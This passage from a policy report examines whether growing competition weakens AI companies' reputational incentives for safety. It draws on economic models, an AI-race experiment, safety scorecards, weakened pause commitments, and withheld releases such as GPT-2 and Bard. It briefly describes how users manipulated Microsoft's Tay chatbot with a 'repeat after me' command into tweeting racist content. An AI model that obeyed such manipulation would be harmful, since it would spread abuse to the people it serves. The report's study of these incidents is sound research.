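Suppose that each unit of reputation adds 1 to the price, that the marginal cost of quality equals the current quality level, that r is 0.1 and that γ is 0.5. Four growers then produce two thirds of the quality that a single grower would, and twenty produce about a quarter. The true decline could be steeper, because Winfree and McCluskey assume that growers match any change in the shared reputation one for one, which they infer from an equation that holds only when reputation has stopped changing. If growers didn't react to reputation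 at all, quality would still fall as N rises, to a quarter of the single grower's level with four growers and a twentieth with twenty.

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016) describes a similar finding by Fleckinger. He studied an industry where firms choose how much to produce and consumers learn only the average quality. Additional firms increased output but lowered quality, because each firm relied on the others to maintain the industry's reputation.

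Firms can free-ride only when buyers can't trace a product to its maker. Customers can usually tell one company's chatbot from another's, so the model probably doesn't describe them well. It describes politicians better, because a law passed after one developer's scandal will normally bind the others too. It also applies when another company builds its product on a model without naming the developer. Adding developers should therefore weaken each one's fear of regulation more than its fear of losing customers, though nobody has tested this for AI.

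Winfree and McCluskey recommend minimum quality standards, which would raise every grower's profits by stopping free-riding. They also consider retaliation, in which the other growers punish a cheat by lowering their own quality for a while if the shared reputation falls too far. They warn that this would keep hurting the reputation after the retaliation ended. Retaliation among AI developers would be worse, because it would mean releasing less safe models.

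A shared name can also encourage firms to invest. Neeman and colleagues consider two firms that may be competent or incompetent, and customers who remember only the last two sales. In some industries a bad product exposes its maker as incompetent. A firm with its own name may then stop trying, because customers have already concluded that it is incompetent. If it shares a name, customers who see one bad product still think that the other firm may be competent, and good work can restore their confidence. Sharing a name therefore makes firms invest more when customers expected little of them to begin with.

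Neeman and colleagues find another benefit of sharing a name in industries that depend on rare expertise, where a good product proves that its maker has it. A firm that neglects quality for a while can recover quickly under its own name but takes longer under a shared one, so sharing gives it more reason to avoid neglect. In these industries, sharing helps when customers already expected the firms to be good.

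These benefits disappear if firms care a lot about the future, because each then has more to gain by letting the other maintain the shared name. The model has only two firms, so it doesn't cover what happens as their number grows, but Neeman and colleagues cite work by Fishman and others in which a shared brand encourages investment only if the group isn't too large.

Newcomers can also inherit a group's bad reputation. Winfree and McCluskey describe a model by Jean Tirole in which new members suffer for the corruption of older members long after those members have left. An AI company founded after a major scandal could face distrust from the start and conclude that caution would bring it little benefit.

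### Racing

Firms may become less careful as rivals multiply, even if outsiders can see everything they do. In the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues describe, each company cuts its testing because the others do. They can all end up in about the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies might cut safety until winning was barely worth it. The winner might even think its own system was worse than having no system at all, but still prefer it to a rival's.

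In the honesty condition, racing increases s, because cheating now saves both money and time that could win the race. With four equal firms in the earlier example, a firm that cheats expects to lose 112.5. If skipping the tests were worth 120, all four would skip them despite close attention from reporters. A race can also lower δ, because companies that believe the next two years will decide everything care little about later profits. Reducing δ from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the expected loss with four firms from 112.5 to 12.5, and caution is no longer worthwhile with as few as five firms. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress could make development more like a one-time game, which gives companies less reason to cooperate.

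The gap between companies may matter more than their number. Askell and colleagues note that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when it is far ahead, so two companies level with each other could race harder than ten companies with one clear leader. Racing is also not inevitable, because late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. If that advantage is large enough, coming first brings little benefit. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, and Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market forces are the most plausible reasons that these companies don't abandon safety.

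Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested racing on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

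The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

The prize may explain why the higher risk had so little effect. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, each player earns 59 points if both always choose Safe. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and earns 110.4 points. In the riskiest group, where the maximum risk was 90%, that single choice carried a 10% chance of losing everything, but its expected payoff was still about 99 points, far more than the 59 from always playing Safe.

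In an exploratory analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was the best predictor of a player's Unsafe choice in the next. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the spiral that Askell and colleagues describe, although the analysis can't show that one choice caused the next.

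The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The rules also favoured risk-taking by players who were behind. Losers never suffered a setback, whereas a real company that is losing a race could still face a scandal. A player with no hope of catching up could therefore choose Unsafe for the higher immediate payment without risking anything.

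Each game in the experiment had two players, and no reporters or customers watched them. So the experiment can't show whether more rivals make people less careful, or whether publicity would have restrained them. A version that compared games with two, four and eight companies, and in which an observer exposed some of the unsafe choices, could test both.

### Is a small group easier to watch?

Vipra and Korinek come closest to stating the claim about scrutiny directly. They write that AI safety researchers have argued that a small number of developers is easier to monitor, but they name no source and give no measurements. They also argue that a monopoly held by one responsible developer would be better than breakneck competition, because society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology.

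But they also see dangers in concentration. A few rich companies could afford to build more powerful models sooner and lobby more effectively against regulation. A company also has less reason to improve its product when customers have little choice, which is why the monopolist in the table based on Bar-Isaac's model cheats. Even if a monopolist is easy to monitor, damaging findings may do it little harm.

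Vipra and Korinek expect one or a few producers to make the most capable models, because training them costs so much, while many other developers compete with less capable ones. This resembles the example with four leaders and ten small firms. New firms that join the less capable group barely change the leaders' incentives. Entrants weaken those incentives if they take a large part of the leaders' profit or press coverage, or if they get close enough to the leaders to start a race.

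## Audits and scorecards that name companies

In the models, companies benefit from publicity about their care only when it distinguishes them from careless companies. Some researchers and campaigners have tried to make this distinction by testing several real companies, naming each one in the results and repeating the test later. These tests are the closest thing to a field experiment on reputational pressure, though nobody has chosen at random which companies to name.

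### Gender Shades and the companies it left out

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections contained few dark-skinned women, so they built their own from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Their study, *Gender Shades*, named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. Software from all three companies had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

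*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported how the three companies' software performed on the same photographs as of August 2018. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The paper also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and 8.7% of people overall, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5% and 6.6%.

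An error rate that fell by 30.4 points must have started above 30%, so Amazon's error rate in August 2018 was about as high as at least one named company's had been before the audit. Amazon and Kairos could also have read *Gender Shades*. Perhaps companies act when an audit names them, but not when they merely learn that similar products have a fault.

The comparison doesn't prove that being named caused the companies to improve, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in the first round. They may have improved just as much from a worse start, or they may always have had weaker software. IBM or Microsoft may already have been working on a new version. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors used, so some of their improvement may not carry over to other faces. With only three companies named and two not, one unusual company could change the result.

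Fixing this fault also improved the product, whereas a company asked to delay a profitable model has much more to lose. The audit is therefore better evidence about measurable faults that are cheap to fix than about caution in general.

If naming does matter, auditors who can afford to test only three companies will leave more of them unnamed as the market grows.

### The Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of what they disclosed about how they built their models, what the models could do and how people used them. The average score was 37 out of 100. The researchers wanted to encourage developers to disclose more and planned to repeat the scoring.

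Researchers contacted 19 developers for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and 14 submitted reports on its 100 indicators. The average score rose to 58, and scores in each of the three areas rose by 6 to 7 points. On average, each report disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. This is unusually direct evidence that scrutiny has an effect, because the companies disclosed the information after the researchers asked for it. But the five developers that sent no report were not scored and were probably less open than the rest, so the rise in the average exaggerates the change across the industry.

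The average score fell back to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

The researchers had also changed the test. They added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average went from 36 to 54 and then to 43. The change in the mix of companies therefore explains some of the fall. The rest could be due to a real retreat, a harder test or both, and the averages don't show which.

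The 2025 researchers also found that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. They suggested that big companies try to avoid especially low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This is a guess about motives, but if it's right, a scorecard does little more than push companies to stay off the bottom. New developers that publish almost nothing would then take pressure off the established ones by ranking below them. That would be another way for a growing market to weaken reputational pressure, even if each listed company got as much attention as before.

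Companies writing to raise their scores are less of a problem for scorecards that grade disclosure than for other assessments, because the researchers want disclosure. But a developer can get credit for clearly describing a poor safety process. Even in 2025, companies tended to disclose that they had evaluated their models for risks but said much less about their methods or about involving outsiders.

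### Checking promises made to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies signed up that September. They promised to make sure their products were safe before release, to secure their models, and to earn the public's trust. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded the companies that signed the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The average there was 17%, and most companies scored zero.

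A zero means that the auditors found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. A company may protect them well and still score zero, because companies with excellent security have good reasons not to describe it in detail.

The wording of the promises also made them hard to check. The July version covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could sign without committing to much. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most advanced model. An auditor therefore had to work out which models each promise covered before checking whether the company had kept it.

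### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, publishes the scorecard that deals most directly with safety. The scorecard's stated purpose is to make companies' practices comparable, ["creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards"].

Staff at the institute collect public documents, news reports and test results, and send each company a survey. They give the evidence to a panel of outside experts, who grade each company from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Existential safety covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Each panellist decides how much weight to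 give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each area, then averages the six areas.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rated seven companies in July 2025. The institute added Alibaba Cloud in the December 2025 edition and Mistral in the July 2026 edition. A score of 4 corresponds to an A and 0 to an F.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
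| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

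The seven companies graded in all three editions averaged 1.40 in the first, 1.64 in the second and 1.47 in the third. They showed no clear improvement over a year of grading by the institute's own measure, and Anthropic's score hardly changed. They might have done worse without the index. The panel is also supposed to grade companies against absolute standards, and a company may need to do more each year to earn the same grade as its models become more capable.

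Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If five panellists grade an area, one of them can lower the overall score by about that much by grading that area one full letter lower. The panel also changed, from six members to eight and then to seven. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the panellists disagreed.

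The criteria also changed, though the institute says it kept them largely stable. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 and then to 37. After July 2025, the institute moved lobbying on safety laws from the governance area to information sharing. In 2026 it added indicators for serious incidents and military use of AI, so a company's grade for current harms could fall because graders were assessing something new.

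Chinese developers are the hardest to compare, and their grades are poor evidence about reputation. In July 2025 the institute cautioned that it was grading them on self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. Later editions gave the panel background on Chinese rules. DeepSeek's score then nearly tripled in five months and lost most of that gain in the next seven, which seems to reflect how graders read the evidence more than any change in the company. In 2026 the institute said that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflected their regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety.

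### What companies changed between editions

The institute's advice to each company is more informative than the grades, because readers can check whether the company followed it. In July 2025 the institute told four companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had already published its policy, and it did so after reporters exposed the restrictive terms it imposed on staff.

| Advice in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
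|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a whistleblowing policy | Had published one |
| Google DeepMind: publish a whistleblowing policy | Had not published one, but had shared some details |
| Meta: publish a whistleblowing policy | Had not published one, but had shared some details |
| xAI: publish a whistleblowing policy | Had not published one |
| xAI: strengthen its draft safety framework | Had published a framework, which named no clear decision-maker |
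| Z.ai: publish the framework it promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul | Had not published one |
| DeepSeek: publish a safety framework | Had not published one |

Anthropic's response is the best evidence that the index influences companies. After the July 2025 advice, Anthropic answered the institute's survey for the first time, shared details of its policy and promised a public version, which it later released. The order of events is consistent with reputational pressure, especially since OpenAI had already set a public standard for Anthropic to match. But the institute hasn't shown why Anthropic published the policy, and the company may have planned to do so anyway.

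xAI published its framework in August 2025, a month after the index criticised the draft. Law offers a rival explanation for much of the later activity. The institute itself noted that five companies had published or updated frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. California's SB 53, for instance, tells developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

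Most of the improvements in the table consist of publishing a document. Companies did worse on more demanding practices. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risks. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, to show whether the model makes an attack easier. A year later, the panel found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it examined. It also found almost no independent review of companies' own safety tests. Some companies that brought in outside testers paid them, and OpenAI reported that external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

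### The promises to pause

In July 2026 WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered the institute's summer 2026 index for public radio listeners in the United States. The index's panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

Anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new documents, so it doesn't depend on how strictly the panel graded. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of larger models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Its 2026 policy dropped that unilateral promise and made any delay depend partly on its lead over rivals. OpenAI's change dates from April 2025, earlier than the headline suggests. The finding therefore describes a drift over several years rather than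 a sudden collapse between two editions.

A company can weaken a promise without changing its conduct. If it never intended to pause, withdrawing the promise made it more honest, and a company that keeps the promise on paper could still break it. But these companies knew that critics would compare the versions, and any reputational damage they expected wasn't enough to stop them from making the change.

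Between July 2025 and July 2026, the index's safety framework grades rose for all four companies accused of weakening their frameworks. Anthropic's rose from C to B−, OpenAI's from C to C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C, and Meta's from D+ to C−. The higher grades were for the weakened frameworks or their successors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still judged its framework the most detailed. Part of the rise may come from a change of method. The non-profit SaferAI analysed this area in 2025, while in 2026 the institute used SaferAI's indicators but had its own panel do all the scoring.

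### Who chooses the test

The panel isn't neutral about AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of its members, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share serious concerns about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company that thinks such a ban is a mistake loses credit.

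The institute replies that it chose panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and gives them a fixed description of each grade. It concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. This bias probably affects the overall level of the grades more than the companies' ranking. A panel that worries about extinction will grade every company harshly on existential safety, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic scores eight times as much as Mistral.

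Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its customers decide how to adapt such a model and can add the safety controls they need, so much of the safety work happens outside Mistral. The argument has some merit, since a developer can't monitor misuse of a model that runs on somebody else's computers. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework and test its models before release, and Mistral had no published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

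Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a survey response, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That explains some of the missing evidence but doesn't address Mistral's complaint about the criteria.

### Writing for the score

Companies can raise their grades on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard by answering its survey. The survey lets them supply evidence that the panel wouldn't otherwise have, and responding counts as an indicator in its own right. Three of the seven companies, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, responded in summer 2025. Five companies responded for each of the next two editions.

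In July 2026 the five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that didn't. Since December 2025, Meta had answered for the first time and risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI had stopped answering and fallen from fourth to seventh. The survey can't fully explain these changes, since Alibaba Cloud also rose two places without answering it. Meta had also published a fuller framework and done more testing, and the panel criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors. Still, companies that care about their grades have a strong reason to answer the survey, and the institute can't verify their answers.

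Tegmark told Axios that the high participation "shows that they care", and that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. That is plausible, and it would count as reputational pressure. But he runs the organisation that publishes the index, and he gave no example of a decision that changed. A company that cares about its grade can respond by assigning someone to complete the survey, without changing its practices.

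The institute acknowledges most of this. It says that it can't easily tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Evaluators working inside companies could check some of these claims. For now, the institute mainly compensates by looking for evidence of conduct wherever it can. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, was reasonable on paper, but the panel marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. The panel could do this only because the dispute had become public, so a company that silenced its critics more successfully would keep the better grade.

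The institute also presents its advice as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Easy improvements are worth having, and a published whistleblowing policy may help an employee decide whether to speak up. But if companies pick the easiest items, their scores will rise faster than their safety improves.

Graders could make it harder for companies to target the score by holding back part of the test. Buolamwini and Raji could have tested the named companies on a second, unseen set of faces and compared the improvement on the old and new photographs. The institute could similarly grade a few practices that it hadn't announced in advance. If companies had improved only on the published indicators, they would have been writing to raise their scores.

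## Releases held back for fear of embarrassment, 2016 to 2023

Withholding a working AI system is better evidence of a company's caution than publishing a policy, because the company gives up customers, feedback and credit. Between 2016 and 2022, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta each withheld or withdrew a language system, and each time someone inside or outside the company suspected that concern for its image was part of the reason.

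### Microsoft withdraws Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Users got it to call for a race war and suggest that Hitler was right, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Users could tell Tay "repeat after me" and it would tweet whatever followed, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016). A Microsoft spokesperson first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Its head of research, Peter Lee, admitted a "critical oversight". On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and it tweeted about drugs before being shut down again, according to Wikipedia's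 *Tay (chatbot)*.

Microsoft had its reputation to protect, but Tay was also a research project that was abusing the people it was meant to entertain. Microsoft lost little by removing it, and a company that didn't care about its image might have done the same.

Tay probably had more effect on what companies did later. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reported that large technology companies had been nervous since debacles like Tay. Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design* quoted Lee drawing a different lesson, that a company can't fully predict misuse without learning from mistakes. Microsoft already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, but neither that experience nor its preparations for abuse had revealed the problem.

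### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a few lines of text into a fairly coherent article. It published a small version with 117 million parameters but withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, saying that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. In May OpenAI called the plan a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions gradually while it watched how people used the smaller ones. It had released the second-largest version by August and released the largest in November.

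The fullest account of OpenAI's motives is Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that people who saw the model in 2018 were worried, and that some told him not to release it before the US elections that November. Around the end of the year, he used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus and posted the samples to colleagues, which alarmed them more.

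Cameron also gave reasons that had less to do with the danger of GPT-2 itself. OpenAI wanted to set a precedent, because staff thought AI researchers would need to publish more cautiously within a few years. It also wanted to shape the discussion before Google did. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed generating "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model.

If OpenAI hoped to look good, it failed with other researchers. Many accused it of exaggerating a small advance, and some resented that journalists had tried the model first. Others suspected that it wanted to impress investors, since it was raising money that year and moving away from non-profit status. The interviews can't rule out that motive, because Cameron was explaining his own employer's decision after the fact. But he said that staff had expected a bad reaction. OpenAI recruits AI researchers,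 so it had reason to care about their opinion, which in this case was a reason to publish.

A German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, told Shevlane that the norm in the field was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". In June 2019 Leahy announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would publish his version unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy described the possible misuses to him and didn't persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making future AI safe, then told him that this model was probably fairly harmless, but that publishing it would undermine a habit of caution that more dangerous models would require. Leahy gave up the plan, partly because he didn't want people to remember him as the first to break the norm. (His copy turned out to be much worse than the original.)

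### Companies that followed OpenAI

Several companies held back similar systems over the following year. Shevlane's account shows how mixed their reasons were.

| Developer | What it held back | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May 2019 | Larger copies of GPT-2 | Following OpenAI; an employee said that going first would be unfair to it |
| AI21, 2019 | A model similar to GPT-2 | Respect for colleagues, though it thought they overstated the risk |
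| NVIDIA, August 2019 | Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters | Avoiding bad press, according to Cameron |
| Google, January 2020 | A chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters | Unsolved problems with safety and bias |
| Microsoft, February 2020 | Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion parameters | The risks of text generation, according to Cameron |

Cameron believed that OpenAI had drawn enough attention to misuse to change how the press treated new models, and that other companies responded to this change. That would be reputational pressure as this report uses the term. But Cameron was crediting his own employer, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind the Google and Microsoft models.

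Shevlane argued that companies can hold work back more easily than universities can. Companies employ lawyers and public relations staff, who worry about risky releases, and their internal reviewers can block a paper. A university has little power to stop a researcher from publishing.

The delay ended as more groups copied GPT-2. Training such a model cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in computing. Two graduate students at Brown University published one of similar quality in August 2019, and the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger one in September. Shevlane estimated that the staged release kept such a model from malicious users for about four to seven months. Cameron admitted that the copies contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the largest version.

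Once anyone can download an equivalent model, a company protects almost nobody by withholding its own. Growth in the number of developers can therefore weaken caution, even if each one gets as much press coverage as before and none is racing.

### Meta withdraws Galactica

In August 2022 Meta's chatbot BlenderBot made racist comments, but Meta defended it and kept it online. In November Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days. Critics had complained that its summaries of scientific research were inaccurate and sometimes biased.

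Both systems got bad press, so bad press alone doesn't explain why Meta withdrew only one. Inaccuracy may have been a worse fault in a scientific tool than offensiveness was in an experimental chatbot. Meta did generally take publicity seriously. A person familiar with its internal discussions told reporters that staff had to explain, before a launch or publication, how people might misinterpret their work. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, and as part of the same process compliance experts checked that products obeyed a 2011 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission on user data.

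OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Like Meta's Galactica, it made routine factual errors, but OpenAI left it up and it gained more than a million users in five days. A Google employee quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer thought that people were giving OpenAI less scrutiny because it was newer and had "fewer sins to pay for". That may be right, though ChatGPT was useful for many more things than Galactica. Meta's earlier chatbot, BlenderBot, changed the subject when users asked about religion. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed its poor reception on caution, saying it was boring because Meta had made it safe.

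### Google changes course

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could have rivalled ChatGPT. From August 2022 it let consumers try a limited version in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google had received bad publicity in 2018, when its staff protested against a contract to analyse images from Pentagon drones and the public objected to Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants without disclosing that it was a bot. Google published a set of AI principles afterwards.

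ChatGPT's release is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how a new competitor affects a cautious company, because neither the law nor Google's own technology had time to change much.

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a panel of Google executives met to review the company's AI plans. At a staff meeting around the same time, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity by holding LaMDA back. CNBC first reported the answers. According to Entrepreneur, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Gizmodo reported that he and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, both thought releasing models too quickly could damage the brand. But Dean also said Google wanted to get language models into real products, and 9to5Google (2022) quoted him as saying ChatGPT's approach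 met "a need that people seem to have".

Google was already speeding up. In December 2022 Pichai declared a "code red", and the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back for meetings on its AI strategy. But later that month, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported a senior Google executive's warnings about the technology's risks.

On 20 January 2023 the New York Times described internal Google slides that set out the new approach. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, had created a "green lane" for faster reviews, and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. According to the version of the report in Deccan Herald, getting facts right and ensuring safety remained priorities for a chatbot in search, but Google set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate speech and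 misinformation rather than prevent them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would take less risk as its models became more powerful.

In February 2023, a promotional demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard contained an error, and shares in Google's parent company then fell. Google released Bard to the public in March. *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* (Rowe, 2023) describes a Bloomberg report that staff had warned against the launch in internal messages and that managers had overruled an official risk assessment in March.

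### Why had Google waited?

Dean's answer is direct evidence that Google was worried about its reputation, although it was also a respectable explanation to give disappointed staff. Other employees complained that Google never turned its most advanced technology into products because it feared bad publicity, for example if a model showed bias.

Google also had a search business worth $149 billion to protect, and a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team, thought Google had been slow because it had no business reason strong enough to justify risking its reputation. ChatGPT's apparent threat to search gave it such a reason.

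Suppose, hypothetically, that Google would earn 5 from releasing a chatbot but expects to lose 20 from embarrassing mistakes, so it waits. Then a rival threatens search profits of 30, which Google can save by releasing its own chatbot. Google would now gain 35, more than the 20 it still expects to lose from embarrassment, so it releases the chatbot. In the honesty condition discussed earlier, the gain from carelessness has risen while the penalty has stayed the same.

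Microsoft's behaviour supports Gebru's account, because fear for a valuable brand can't by itself explain why Google waited when Microsoft didn't. Microsoft was also a large, famous company and had already been through the Tay scandal, yet it invested billions in OpenAI and put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023. It had a much smaller search business to lose and could hope to take some of Google's customers.

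Legal risk is harder to separate from reputational risk. Google's slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks of the technology, and a chatbot that gave one authoritative answer could have made the company more liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarised. When Dean spoke of reputational risk, he may partly have meant trouble with courts and regulators.

LaMDA may also not have been good enough to release. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said that the technology behind ChatGPT wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that OpenAI had spent two years collecting public feedback on its models. If so, Google's caution had made its product worse. Running costs could also have been an obstacle, but the reporting contains little evidence about them.

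ChatGPT may not have caused the release. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. ChatGPT still seems to have contributed to the faster reviews and the lower bar, because the slides described them as part of Google's response.

Google became less cautious after a rival appeared, as the claim about scrutiny predicts, but not because it was getting less attention. Reporters wrote far more about chatbots after ChatGPT than before, and they obtained Google's internal slides within weeks. Competition explains the change better, though ChatGPT's popularity may also have convinced Google that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, lowering the reputational loss it expected. The timing of the change is consistent with both explanations.

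### Did smaller companies have less to lose?

Dean's comparison with a small start-up fits the theory that firms with more future profit to lose are more careful. Two start-ups, You.com and Perplexity, were also offering search chatbots by January 2023, while Google was still testing.

The GPT-2 episode fits this pattern less well. OpenAI was a small laboratory when it withheld the model, and Hugging Face and AI21 were small companies when they followed. Salesforce, a large company, published its model in full, though it worried about how this would look. It consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, who gave it questions to consider but made no recommendation, and it kept its answers confidential. Shevlane thought Salesforce's paper made the process sound more like public consultation than it was.

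A company's public statements about itself may matter as well as its size. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, so releasing a model that its own staff found alarming would have looked inconsistent.

Google's caution also led researchers who wanted to see their work in products to leave and found start-ups, including Character.AI and Cohere. A company that expects to lose its best people if it delays a release is under reputational pressure to be less careful.

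### Did the delays protect the public?

A company that fears embarrassment has a reason to prevent harms that people would blame on it, but not necessarily other harms. NVIDIA kept its Megatron model private but published the code for training it. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that a high school student with enough money could use the code to build a similar model. Microsoft researchers published another chatbot but left out a small piece of code it needed to reply, and one of them linked to replacements that other people had written. Both companies made themselves less closely associated with the output, but did not make misuse much harder.

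Google's cloud computing team gave the Brown students free computing power for their copy of GPT-2. According to one of the students, the team asked them to release the model quietly because it didn't want press stories about Google handing out "dangerous compute". This concern about publicity changed how the students announced the model, but they still let anyone download it.

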